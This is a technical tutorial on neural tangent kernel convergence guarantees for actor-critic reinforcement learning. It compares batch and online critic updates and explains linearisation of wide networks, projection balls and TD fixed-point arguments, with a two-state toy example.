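# Neural Tangent Kernel Guarantees for Actor-Critic Learning with Batch and Online Critic Updates

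## Actor-critic learning and what a convergence guarantee says

A reinforcement learning program learns by trial and error. It takes actions in an environment, receives rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to receive more. Actor-critic algorithms do this with two models that train together. The actor chooses the actions. The critic estimates the long-run reward that will follow from them, and the actor uses those estimates to learn which actions to take more often. Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999) analysed an early version in which the critic was a linear function of fixed features and the actor moved in an approximate gradient direction. Today both models are usually neural networks.

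A convergence guarantee for such an algorithm is a theorem that bounds the distance between what the algorithm has learned and some goal. For neural networks, many of these theorems rely on the neural tangent kernel, which lets a proof treat a very wide network as nearly linear. Convergence theorems can establish very different results. For example, one may concern the final policy, and another the best policy found at any point during training.

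### The decision problem

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that the next state will be $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 scales a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, which keeps the total finite. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the total cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$.

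The state value is the discounted reward that a policy collects on average from a given state onwards. The action value is the same quantity when the first action is fixed in advance:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k r(s_k,a_k)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

Since $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the policy's own choice of action, the second formula turns into an equation for $Q^\pi$ alone, the Bellman equation:

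$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q^\pi(s',a').$$

The advantage $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$ measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The goal is to maximise $J(\pi)$, the average of $V^\pi$ over the starting states. $J^*$ is the highest value of $J$ any policy achieves.

The toy example used below has two states and $\gamma=0.9$, and every run starts in state 1. In state 1, the action "stay" gives a reward of 0.5 and leads back to state 1, while "move" gives no reward and leads to state 2. State 2 has a single action, which gives a reward of 1 and leads back to state 2, so its value is $1/(1-0.9)=10$. A policy that always stays has $V^\pi(1)=5$, whereas moving at once is worth $0.9\times 10=9$, so the advantage of "move" under the always-stay policy is $+4$.

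### The two updates

The critic is a function $Q_\omega(s,a)$ with weights $\omega$, and it learns by temporal-difference (TD) learning. After a transition from $(s,a)$ to $(s',a')$ with reward $r$, the algorithm computes the TD error and moves the weights in proportion to it, with step size $\beta$:

$$\delta=r+\gamma Q_\omega(s',a')-Q_\omega(s,a),\qquad \omega\leftarrow\omega+\beta\,\delta\,\nabla_\omega Q_\omega(s,a).$$

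In a critic that stores one number per state-action pair, the average of $\delta$ is zero at every pair exactly when $Q_\omega$ solves the Bellman equation. The update differentiates only the estimate $Q_\omega(s,a)$ and treats the target $r+\gamma Q_\omega(s',a')$ as a constant, even though the target depends on the same weights. TD learning is therefore not ordinary gradient descent on a fixed loss, and its convergence must be proved separately.

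The actor is a policy $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, usually a softmax, which turns one score per action into probabilities. Its update rests on the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big],\qquad d^\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k\Pr(s_k=s).$$

Here $d^\pi$ is the discounted visitation distribution, which weights early visits to a state more heavily than late ones. The theorem also holds with $Q^\pi$ in place of $A^\pi$. Subtracting any function of the state changes nothing on average, because action probabilities always sum to one and their gradients therefore sum to zero, but it does reduce the noise. The actor does not know $A^\pi$, so it substitutes the critic's version and takes a step of size $\alpha$:

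$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,A_\omega(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s),\qquad A_\omega(s,a)=Q_\omega(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\pi_\theta(a'\mid s)\,Q_\omega(s,a').$$

Many papers instead use a critic that estimates state values. The TD error then also serves as the advantage estimate, since with an exact critic its expected value given $s$ and $a$ is $A^\pi(s,a)$. Others replace the plain gradient with the natural policy gradient, which rescales the step according to how strongly each weight affects the action probabilities.

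### Batch critic and online critic

The formulas leave open how often each update happens. With a batch critic, the algorithm freezes the actor, runs $H$ critic updates, and only then changes the actor, $K$ times over:

```
for k = 1, ..., K:
    repeat H times, with θ fixed:
        draw (s, a, r, s', a') using the policy π_θ
        δ ← r + γ Q_ω(s', a') − Q_ω(s, a)
        ω ← ω + β δ ∇Q_ω(s, a)
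    draw (s, a) using the policy π_θ
    θ ← θ + α A_ω(s, a) ∇log π_θ(a|s)
```

With an online critic, both networks change at every step of one continuing interaction:

```
start from some s, with a drawn from π_θ
for t = 1, ..., T:
    take action a, observe r and s', draw a' from π_θ
    δ ← r + γ Q_ω(s', a') − Q_ω(s, a)
    ω ← ω + β_t δ ∇Q_ω(s, a)
    θ ← θ + α_t A_ω(s, a) ∇log π_θ(a|s)
    (s, a) ← (s', a')
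```

The first listing uses about $T=KH$ environment steps, plus those needed to collect the actor's own samples. Practical implementations often average each actor update over many samples.

A batch critic gathers fresh data from every new policy. "Batch" here refers neither to mini-batches, the small groups of examples over which most neural network training averages its gradients, nor to learning from a fixed dataset, which is what "batch" or "offline" reinforcement learning normally means. *Weak Convergence Analysis of Online Neural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lam, Sirignano and Wang, 2026) calls this scheme "offline/batch", and other papers call it "double-loop", "nested-loop" or "decoupled".

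Online schemes come in two kinds. In a two-timescale scheme, the ratio $\alpha_t/\beta_t$ of actor to critic step size goes to zero, so the policy is almost fixed relative to the critic's updates. In a single-timescale scheme, the ratio stays constant.

Chen and Zhao (2022), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic*, argue that the batch critic uses most of its data to evaluate one temporary policy accurately, even though the next policy will have similar values. They also consider the two-timescale scheme wasteful because it artificially slows the actor down. Lam and colleagues add that an online algorithm completes far more optimisation steps in the same computing time. These are good reasons to prefer online critics in practice. Theoretical work still uses the batch critic because it makes a proof much easier, owing to how the actor and critic networks depend on each other.

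### Why the coupling is hard

If the policy never changed, the critic would face the standard problem of estimating a fixed policy's values from that policy's own data. But the actor determines which states the critic is trained on, and the critic's errors affect the actor's next update. In *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2026), the slowly changing quantity, here the actor, "controls both the sampling law and the projected update".

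In the toy example, suppose the critic starts with all estimates at zero and the actor almost always stays. The critic soon learns that staying is worth about 5, but it has hardly any data on state 2, so its estimate for "move" remains near zero. Its estimated advantage for "move" is then about $-5$, but the true advantage is about $+4$. Whenever the actor moves, the update makes moving less likely, so the critic gets even less data on state 2.

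A proof has to rule out this loop, and the simplest way is to assume that it doesn't occur. Chen and Zhao, for example, assume that every policy the actor can represent explores enough for the critic's problem to have a unique solution, and that under every such policy the states approach their long-run frequencies at the same geometric rate. Hamza and Chen (2026), in *Achieving $\epsilon^{-2}$ Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions*, point out that such assumptions are circular, since checking them requires control over the sequence of policies whose convergence is in question. Their algorithm updates both the actor and the critic at every step but takes its data from a separate, fixed policy that tries every action, so changes in the actor no longer affect which data the critic receives. They then need to assume only that some policy exists under which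 every state can be reached from every other. However, the critic must correct for learning about one policy from another's data, and the proof must handle the possibility that the critic's estimates become unbounded.

### How guarantees differ

An asymptotic theorem concerns only the limit of infinite training, while a finite-time theorem bounds the error after a stated number of steps. In *A Finite-Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor-Critic Methods*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) wanted a finite-time theorem because it shows how many samples the algorithm needs and how to choose its two step sizes. Authors usually report the result as a sample complexity, the number of environment steps after which the error is at most $\epsilon$. Wu and colleagues obtained $\tilde O(\epsilon^{-2.5})$ for a two-timescale scheme with a linear critic, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Chen and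 Zhao obtained $\tilde O(\epsilon^{-2})$ for a single-timescale scheme.

**Stationary point or best policy.** Both of those results measure error by $\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2$, so they concern stationary points, policies at which the gradient is zero. A policy can have a small gradient and still be poor. In the toy example, a softmax actor that chooses "move" with probability 0.001 has a squared gradient of about 0.003, but its policy is worth 5.04 against a best possible 9. The gradient is small because it weights each action's advantage by the action's probability, and this policy hardly ever takes the better action.

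A guarantee of reaching a stationary point can be converted into one of approaching the best policy, but the complexity gets worse. *On the Convergence of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic* (Kumar, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses a known inequality for softmax policies with one parameter per state-action pair, $J^*-J(\theta)\le C\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|$. The constant $C$ grows as the policy's probability of the best action shrinks, which is what goes wrong in the example. If $C$ stays bounded, guaranteeing a gap $J^*-J(\theta)$ of $\epsilon$ takes a squared gradient norm of order $\epsilon^2$, so a complexity of $\epsilon^{-2}$ for stationary points becomes $\epsilon^{-4}$ for the best policy. Kumar and colleagues reach $\epsilon^{-3}$ by bounding the gap directly. Such exponents are comparable only when $\epsilon$ measures the same quantity, since the same result is $\epsilon^{-2}$ if $\epsilon$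 bounds the squared gradient norm and $\epsilon^{-4}$ if it bounds the norm itself.

**Best, average or last iterate.** Let $g_k$ be the error of the policy after $k$ actor updates. A best-iterate guarantee bounds $\min_{k\le K} g_k$, an average-iterate guarantee bounds $\frac1K\sum_{k\le K} g_k$, and a last-iterate guarantee bounds $g_K$. The minimum never exceeds the average, so an average-iterate bound implies a best-iterate bound. Neither ensures that the last policy has small error. Suppose the error is 1 whenever $k$ is a perfect square and 0 otherwise. The average over $K$ updates is about $1/\sqrt K$, which goes to zero, but the error keeps returning to 1. Lam and colleagues point out that a bound on the minimum doesn't identify the step that produced the good policy, so finding it requires evaluating the candidates separately. An average-iterate bound is a little more useful because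 it also bounds the expected error of a policy picked uniformly at random from the run.

**Independent samples or one running trajectory.** Many proofs assume that each state is drawn independently from $d^\pi$ or from the stationary distribution (the long-run frequencies of states under the current policy). In practice, an algorithm gets successive, correlated states under a policy that keeps changing. Chen and Zhao analyse both cases. Given their assumption about mixing, the error falls as $\log^2 T/\sqrt T$ on one trajectory, only modestly slower than the $1/\sqrt T$ rate with independent samples. An algorithm can also draw independent samples from $d^\pi$ by running the policy from a starting state, stopping after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, and keeping the state where it stopped. This takes about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps per sample. Kumar and colleagues instead describe picking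 a state uniformly from the finished run, which gives the early states too much weight. Lam and colleagues avoid independent draws by running two trajectories side by side. The critic's trajectory is an ordinary one, while the actor's jumps back to a starting state with probability $1-\gamma$ at each transition, which makes its long-run state frequencies equal to $d^\pi$.

**Discounted or average reward.** Some papers maximise the average reward per step instead of the discounted reward. Values then measure how much reward a state brings above that average, and the TD error for a state-value critic becomes $r-\eta+V_\omega(s')-V_\omega(s)$, where $\eta$ is a running estimate of the average reward. The actor and critic both use the stationary distribution, so a second trajectory isn't needed, but the proof must track the error in $\eta$ as well as the actor and critic errors. Bounds from the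 two settings are not directly comparable, because discounted values can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$ and bounds often contain high powers of that factor.

Four of the results above sort as follows.

| Work | Models | Goal | Iterate | Data | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Zhao | linear critic | stationary point | average | one trajectory | average |
| Kumar and colleagues | tables | best policy | last | independent samples | discounted |
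| Hamza and Chen | tables | best policy | last | one trajectory of a fixed policy | discounted |
| Lam and colleagues | neural networks, in the limit of infinite width | stationary point; best policy under an extra assumption | last | two trajectories | discounted |

### Reading a theorem

Consider an invented theorem of a common shape.

> *In a discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions, let actor and critic be networks of width $m$. Run the batch-critic algorithm for $K$ actor updates with $H$ critic updates each and step sizes $\alpha=1/\sqrt K$, $\beta=1/\sqrt H$, drawing all states independently from the distributions that the updates require. Then*
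> $$\min_{k\le K}\mathbb{E}\big[J^*-J(\theta_k)\big]\;\le\;\frac{C_1}{\sqrt K}+\frac{C_2}{H^{1/4}}+\frac{C_3\sqrt K}{m^{1/4}}+C_4\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}.$$

The right-hand side is explicit in $K$, $H$ and $m$, so the guarantee is finite-time. On the left, the minimum and $J^*$ mean that the guarantee compares the best iterate with the best policy. The text above the formula specifies the sampling and the reward. The last term, the approximation error $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$, is the error of the best function the critic class can represent, so training cannot remove it.

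Ignoring constants, reducing the first two terms of the bound to $\epsilon$ takes $K\approx\epsilon^{-2}$ and $H\approx\epsilon^{-4}$, so the theorem needs $T=KH\approx\epsilon^{-6}$ critic updates, or a million for $\epsilon=0.1$. Comparisons with other papers depend on whether they count samples or updates. *Closing the Gap* (2024) proves a last-iterate sample complexity of $\tilde O(\epsilon^{-3})$ with a neural critic, but Kumar and colleagues calculate that its algorithm reuses stored samples so often that it processes about $\epsilon^{-5}$ samples, counting repeats.

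How wide must the network be? With $K\approx\epsilon^{-2}$, the third term falls to $\epsilon$ only when $m\approx\epsilon^{-8}$, a hundred million units for $\epsilon=0.1$.

At a fixed width, the third term of the bound grows with $K$. The bound is tightest near $K\approx m^{1/4}$, where it is of order $m^{-1/8}$. It then worsens until it exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest gap possible with rewards between 0 and 1, and so no longer rules out any gap. The step size $\alpha=1/\sqrt K$ also depends on the planned length of the run. The theorem therefore applies to separate runs of fixed length and doesn't directly cover a single run that continues indefinitely.

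## Replacing a wide network by its linear approximation

The proof replaces each neural network with a function that is linear in its weights, analyses that function, and then adds the error from the replacement. This error is small for a wide network, and it appears as width terms such as $C_3\sqrt K/m^{1/4}$ in the invented theorem.

### The network and its tangent kernel

Let the vector $x\in\mathbb{R}^d$, of length at most 1, encode a state-action pair. Much of the theory uses a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units:

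$$f(x;w)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m b_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x).$$

The activation function $\sigma$ can be the ReLU, $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$, or a smooth function such as the sigmoid. The weight vectors $w_i$ start as independent standard normal draws and the $b_i$ as random signs $\pm1$. Many proofs train only the $w_i$ and keep the $b_i$ fixed. The critic uses $f$ directly as its value estimate, and the actor uses a second copy to score actions before the softmax. The sum has $m$ terms of order 1 with random signs, so its size is about $\sqrt m$, and dividing by $\sqrt m$ keeps the initial output of order 1 at every width.

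The first-order expansion around the initial weights $w(0)$ is

$$f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x;w)=f(x;w(0))+\nabla_w f(x;w(0))\cdot(w-w(0)).$$

It is linear in $w$ but still non-linear in $x$. The difference $f-f_{\mathrm{lin}}$ is the linearisation error.

Now suppose the algorithm observes an error $\delta$ at input $x'$ and updates $w\leftarrow w+\beta\,\delta\,\nabla_w f(x';w)$. To first order, the output at any other input $x$ changes by $\beta\,\delta\,\kappa(x,x')$, where

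$$\kappa(x,x')=\nabla_w f(x;w)\cdot\nabla_w f(x';w)=(x\cdot x')\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma'(w_i\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x').$$

This is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced for networks of any depth in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. They proved that, as the width grows, the kernel at initialisation approaches a function that does not depend on the random initial weights. Here that follows from the law of large numbers, since the kernel is an average over $m$ independent units.

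For ReLU and two inputs of length 1 at an angle $\varphi$, the limiting kernel is $\cos\varphi\,(\pi-\varphi)/2\pi$. It equals $1/2$ when the inputs coincide and $1/6$ at 60 degrees, so an update that raises the output at one input by 0.3 raises it by 0.1 at the other. It is zero at 90 degrees, so if every state-action pair has its own coordinate, the linearised network learns like a table, with no generalisation between pairs.

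Lam and colleagues also train the output weights. This adds the average of $\sigma(w_i\cdot x)\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x')$ to the kernel and multiplies each unit's term in the original average by the square of its output weight.

### Why a wide network is nearly linear

The gradient of the output at $x$ with respect to the weights has squared length $\kappa(x,x)$, which is of order 1, so the weight vector must move a distance of order 1 to change that output by 1. If the movement is spread evenly over the $m$ units, each unit moves about $m^{-1/2}$.

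The second-order term of the expansion is

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^m\frac{b_i}{\sqrt m}\,\sigma''(w_i\cdot x)\,(\Delta w_i\cdot x)^2.$$

Each squared movement is about $1/m$, so each of the $m$ terms is about $m^{-3/2}$ and the sum is at most about $m^{-1/2}$. This bound is roughly 0.1 at $m=100$ and 0.01 at $m=10{,}000$, compared with a first-order change of 1. The random signs make the terms partly cancel in a single update, but after many updates the weights depend on the signs, so proofs use the worst-case bound instead of relying on cancellation.

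In the lazy regime, the weights of a wide network barely move during training and the NTK stays close to its initial value. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the limit of infinite width the kernel stays constant over any fixed period of training if the total size of the training signal over that period stays bounded. The signal may come from another network, as when a critic trains an actor. The theorem does not cover a training period that grows with the width.

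*On the linearity of large non-linear models* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) shows that the kernel stays constant because the second derivatives are small relative to the gradient, and that small movements of individual weights are not enough. If the output $f(x;w)$ passes through one more non-linear function $\phi$, the weights can move exactly as before, but the new kernel $\phi'(f)^2\kappa$ changes by an order-1 amount as $f$ changes, however wide the network.

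The actor's scores are nearly linear in the weights, but its action probabilities are not, because they pass through a softmax. Actor proofs therefore linearise the scores and keep the softmax. The $1/\sqrt m$ scaling also matters. If the output were divided by $m$ instead, each weight would have to move by an order-1 amount to change the output by 1, and the linearisation argument would fail.

### Smooth activations and ReLU

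For a smooth activation, the proof bounds the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $f$ with respect to the weights. Each $w_i$ affects only its own unit, so the Hessian is block diagonal with $m$ blocks. Its norm is the norm of the largest block, which is at most $\sup|\sigma''|/\sqrt m$. The kernel is a sum of $m$ terms of order $1/m$, so it stays of order 1. If the weights stay within distance $R$ of their initial values, the linearisation error is at most $\tfrac12\sup|\sigma''|\,R^2/\sqrt m$, and the kernel changes by at most order $R/\sqrt m$.

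Liu and colleagues extended the $1/\sqrt m$ bound on the Hessian, up to logarithmic factors, to deep networks with a linear output layer and hidden layers that are all wide. The bound generally fails if even one hidden layer is narrow.

ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at zero, where it doesn't exist, so bounding the Hessian does not bound the linearization error. In *Finite-time analysis of entropy-regularized neural natural actor-critic algorithm*, Çaycı, He and Srikant (2022) count sign changes instead. A ReLU unit is exactly linear in its weights as long as $w_i\cdot x$ keeps its sign. If each $w_i$ moves by at most $R/\sqrt m$, only units that started with $|w_i(0)\cdot x|\le R/\sqrt m$ can switch sign. For an input of length 1, $w_i(0)\cdot x$ is a standard normal variable, so this happens with probability of about $0.8R/\sqrt m$. With $R=1$, about 80 units out of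 10,000 can switch. Each adds at most $R/m$ to the error, so the total is at most about $0.8R^2/\sqrt m$, or 0.008 in this example.

That estimate is for one input. An actor-critic proof needs a bound for all inputs at once, because the changing policy alters which states matter. With probability $1-\delta$ over the initial weights (here $\delta$ is a failure probability), Çaycı and colleagues bound the error at every input of length at most 1 by

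$$\frac{16R}{\sqrt m}\Big(R+\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}+\sqrt{d\log m}\Big).$$

The dependence on width is the same up to a logarithm, but the constants are much worse. With $R=1$, $d=10$ and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is about 2 at $m=10{,}000$, although the linearised output can change by at most 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 takes about six million units. A theorem that hides these constants may be correct and still give no useful guarantee for a network of ordinary size.

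### What a positive definite kernel provides

Take $n$ inputs and collect the kernel values between them in an $n\times n$ matrix $G$, with $G_{ij}=\kappa(x_i,x_j)$ at the initial weights. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose rows are the gradients $\nabla_w f(x_i;w(0))$, so that $G=\Phi\Phi^\top$. If $G$ is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are above zero, it has an inverse. Then for any target values $y$ the weights

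$$w=w(0)+\Phi^\top G^{-1}(y-f_0)$$

give the linearised network exactly the outputs $y$, where $f_0$ is the vector of initial outputs. No other solution is closer to $w(0)$.

Fitting fixed targets by least squares with the linearised network is a convex problem with zero error at its minimum, so it has no poor local minima, which a non-linear network can have. If training follows the gradient in continuous time, the error along an eigenvector of the kernel with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$. Jacot and colleagues computed the two largest eigenvalues for 512 images of handwritten digits as 0.0457 and 0.00108, so the second component takes about 42 times as long to learn as the first. This analysis assumes fixed targets and does not cover TD learning, so a critic needs a further argument.

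If $G$ has a zero eigenvalue, some linear combination of outputs never changes, whatever the data. For example, a ReLU network of the form above always gives $f(2x;w)=2f(x;w)$, so it cannot learn unrelated values for $x$ and $2x$. A polynomial activation causes a similar failure because the outputs are then polynomials in $x$ of fixed degree, which cannot fit arbitrary values at more inputs than they have coefficients.

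The conditions in the theorems rule out these cases:

- Jacot and colleagues proved positive definiteness for inputs on the unit sphere, a network with at least one hidden layer, and a Lipschitz activation (one of bounded slope) that is not a polynomial.
- Lam and colleagues use a version for finite state-action spaces. No two encoded pairs may be multiples of each other. The activation must be twice continuously differentiable, with bounded values and derivatives, and must not be a polynomial. The distribution of the initial hidden weights must cover the whole space, as a normal distribution does.

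The condition that no two different inputs are multiples of each other is easy to meet by adding a coordinate equal to 1 to every input, which gives each unit a bias weight.

Both results concern the kernel in the infinite-width limit, and neither gives the size of its lowest eigenvalue, which shrinks as inputs get closer together. Suppose the ReLU network starts with output zero and must learn $+1$ at one input and $-1$ at another. With the limiting kernel, the weights must move a total distance of at least 2.4 if the inputs are 60 degrees apart, and at least about 10 if they are 6 degrees apart.

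### The projection ball

The linearisation bounds hold only while the weights stay near their initial values, and noisy TD updates could move them too far. Many analysed algorithms therefore project the weights after each update onto the nearest point of a ball around $w(0)$. Çaycı and colleagues keep each critic unit's weights within $R/\sqrt m$ of their initial values. Naskar and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs*, keep the whole weight vector within $R$ of its initial value, which allows a larger set that contains the first.

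A larger ball contains more functions, which lowers the approximation error. But the linearisation error grows as $R^2/\sqrt m$, so holding it at $\epsilon$ takes a width of order $R^4/\epsilon^2$. Çaycı and colleagues require a critic width with the same dependence on $R$ and $\epsilon$.

The toy example shows how large $R$ can get. At a single input of length 1 the limiting ReLU kernel is $1/2$, so the weights must move by at least $10/\sqrt{1/2}\approx 14$ to raise the linearised output from 0 to 10, the value of state 2. Keeping the linearisation error at 0.1 then takes about four million units, ignoring constants. With $\gamma=0.99$ the value of the same state would be 100, and the required width would grow by a factor of 10,000.

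Theorems choose $R$ in different ways. Çaycı and colleagues assume that each value function the critic must learn has the form

$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}_{w_0}\big[v(w_0)\cdot x\;\mathbf{1}\{w_0\cdot x>0\}\big],\qquad \|v(w_0)\|\le\bar\nu,$$

where $w_0$ is a standard normal vector. This is what an infinitely wide linearised ReLU network computes if a unit starting at $w_0$ moves by $v(w_0)/\sqrt m$, up to its sign $b_i$. Their theorem requires $R>\bar\nu$, which is hard to check because $\bar\nu$ depends on the unknown values of every policy the actor visits. Naskar and Aggarwal let $R$ grow as $\log T$ and the width in proportion to $T$. They keep an explicit approximation error, measured against the linearised functions inside the ball. A bound on that error for one radius does not carry over to a smaller one.

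With independent weights, the network's initial output is a random function of order 1, which training must correct. Çaycı and colleagues remove it by initializing units in pairs with equal weights and opposite signs, so that $f(x;w(0))=0$ for every $x$.

Projection also makes the critic's bias, meaning its average error over repeated runs, harder to control. Random errors in a linear critic largely average out, so the bias can be much smaller than the error of a typical run. Cutting off updates at the edge of the ball disturbs this averaging. Naskar and Aggarwal can therefore bound the squared bias only by the mean squared error, and their algorithm needs extra steps to make the bias small efficiently.

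### What linearisation gives up

The linearised network is a linear model whose features, the components of $\nabla_w f(x;w(0))$, are fixed at initialisation. Training changes only the coefficients on these features, so how far an update at one state spreads to others is also fixed. With the ReLU kernel above, the spread between inputs of length 1 depends only on the angle between them. If half the coordinates of $x$ have no effect on reward, they still affect the kernel's value. A network whose weights move substantially can align its units with the useful coordinates and generalise across the others.

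At finite width, the kernel does change somewhat during training. When Jacot and colleagues trained ReLU networks for 200 steps on a simple regression task, the kernel grew visibly at width 500 but hardly changed at width 10,000. They thought the growing kernel might explain why narrower networks seemed to learn faster in a separate test on handwritten digits.

Successful training doesn't require a constant kernel either. Liu and colleagues constructed wide networks with a non-linear output and proved that gradient descent trains them even though the kernel changes by an order-1 amount. A network outside the lazy regime may therefore learn well, but a proof based on linearisation doesn't apply to it.

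## Bounding the critic's error for a fixed policy

With a batch critic, the actor stays frozen during critic training, so the proof deals with one policy at a time. It tracks the linearised critic towards a fixed point under noise-free updates, then adds the error from sampling noise, finite width and a limited function class. *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proved the first finite-time bound of this kind for wide networks, and most of the argument below comes from that paper. Here $H$ is the number of critic updates, which papers on the critic alone usually write as $T$.

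### The mean update and its fixed point

Let $\mu$ be the stationary distribution of state-action pairs under the frozen policy. Draw $x$ from $\mu$, observe the reward $r$, and let $x'$ be the next pair. On average, a TD update moves the weights in the direction

$$\bar g(w)=\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(r+\gamma f(x';w)-f(x;w))\,\nabla_w f(x;w)\big],$$

after which the algorithm projects them back onto the ball of radius $R$ around $w(0)$. In the linearised critic the gradient is a fixed vector $\phi(x)=\nabla_w f(x;w(0))$, and the mean update becomes

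$$\bar g_0(w)=\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(r+\gamma f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x';w)-f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x;w))\,\phi(x)\big].$$

In general, $\bar g_0$ is not the gradient of any loss. If it were, standard optimisation theory would finish the proof. Consider a policy that moves round a cycle of three states, and a critic that stores one value per state. The update at state 1 depends on the estimate for state 2, but the update at state 2 depends on the estimate for state 3 and not on that for state 1. If the updates were derivatives of one function, the update at state 1 would be as sensitive to the estimate for state 2 as the update at state 2 is to the estimate for state 1. However, Yann Ollivier proved in 2018 that TD is exactly gradient descent when the chain is reversible, meaning that in the long run it passes from any $x$ to any $y$ as often as from $y$ to $x$. *On the Performance of Temporal Difference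 Learning With Neural Networks* (Tian, Paschalidis and Olshevsky, 2023) builds on that result.

Without a loss to minimise, the proof aims for a fixed point. The Bellman operator $\mathcal T^\pi$ turns a function $f$ into $(\mathcal T^\pi f)(x)=\mathbb{E}[r+\gamma f(x')\mid x]$, and the true values $Q^\pi$ are the function it leaves unchanged. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of linearised critics with weights in the ball, and let $\Pi_{\mathcal F}$ map a function to the nearest member of $\mathcal F$, with distance $\|f\|_\mu=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu f(x)^2}$. The target is a weight vector $w^*$ with

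$$f_{\mathrm{lin}}(\cdot\,;w^*)=\Pi_{\mathcal F}\,\mathcal T^\pi f_{\mathrm{lin}}(\cdot\,;w^*).$$

Such a function exists and is unique because $\Pi_{\mathcal F}\mathcal T^\pi$ multiplies distances by at most $\gamma$. The weights $w^*$ need not be unique, since many weight vectors of a wide network give the same outputs.

### Why data from the policy's own distribution matter

Let $\Delta(x)=f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x;w)-f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x;w^*)$, which equals $\phi(x)\cdot(w-w^*)$. Rewards cancel when one subtracts the mean update at $w^*$ from the one at $w$, so

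$$-(\bar g_0(w)-\bar g_0(w^*))\cdot(w-w^*)=\mathbb{E}_\mu[\Delta(x)^2]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\Delta(x)\Delta(x')]\;\ge\;(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\Delta(x)^2].$$

The inequality holds because, by Cauchy–Schwarz, $\mathbb{E}[\Delta(x)\Delta(x')]$ is at most the product of the root mean squares of $\Delta(x)$ and $\Delta(x')$, which are equal because $x$ and $x'$ have the same distribution under the stationary distribution. The mean update therefore always has a component towards $w^*$, even though it is not a gradient.

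A critic with one weight shows why the training data should come from the policy being evaluated. The critic gives state 1 the value $w$ and state 2 the value $2w$. The policy alternates between the two states, and all rewards are zero, so the correct weight is $w=0$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the transition from 1 to 2 changes $w$ by $\beta(2\gamma-1)w=+0.8\beta w$, away from 0, and the transition back changes it by $2\beta(\gamma-2)w=-2.2\beta w$. The policy's data contain both transitions equally often, so the average change is $-0.7\beta w$ and the critic converges. Training only on the transition from 1 to 2 would make it diverge.

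A bound on the critic's error under the stationary distribution $\mu$ can miss states that matter in a discounted problem. In the toy example of staying and moving, any policy that sometimes moves eventually stays in state 2 forever. Then $\mu$ gives state 1 no weight, so a bound on $\|f-Q^\pi\|_\mu$ does not limit the error in the only state where the policy has a choice. The argument still works if the critic instead draws $x$ from the discounted visitation distribution $d^\pi$ and then observes the true next pair $x'$. No pair is more than $1/\gamma$ times as likely under the distribution of $x'$ as under $d^\pi$, so Cauchy–Schwarz gives $1-\sqrt\gamma$ in place of $1-\gamma$. For $\gamma=0.9$, that is 0.051 instead of 0.1.

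### One state, two actions

Suppose there is one state with two equally likely actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\beta=1$, and that the kernel between the two state-action pairs is

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&\rho\\ \rho&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Collect the critic's two errors in a vector $e=f-Q^\pi$. Ignoring the projection, the mean linearised update is

$$e\leftarrow\big(I-\beta\,G D(I-\gamma P)\big)e,$$

where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the pairs' probabilities, here $\tfrac12$ each, and $P$ holds the transition probabilities between pairs, here all $\tfrac12$.

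The error is the sum of a common part, which is equal for both actions, and a difference part, which has opposite signs for the two actions. Each update multiplies the common part by $1-0.05(1+\rho)$ and the difference part by $1-0.5(1-\rho)$.

| Kernel value $\rho$ | Common part | Difference between actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.905 | 0.95 |

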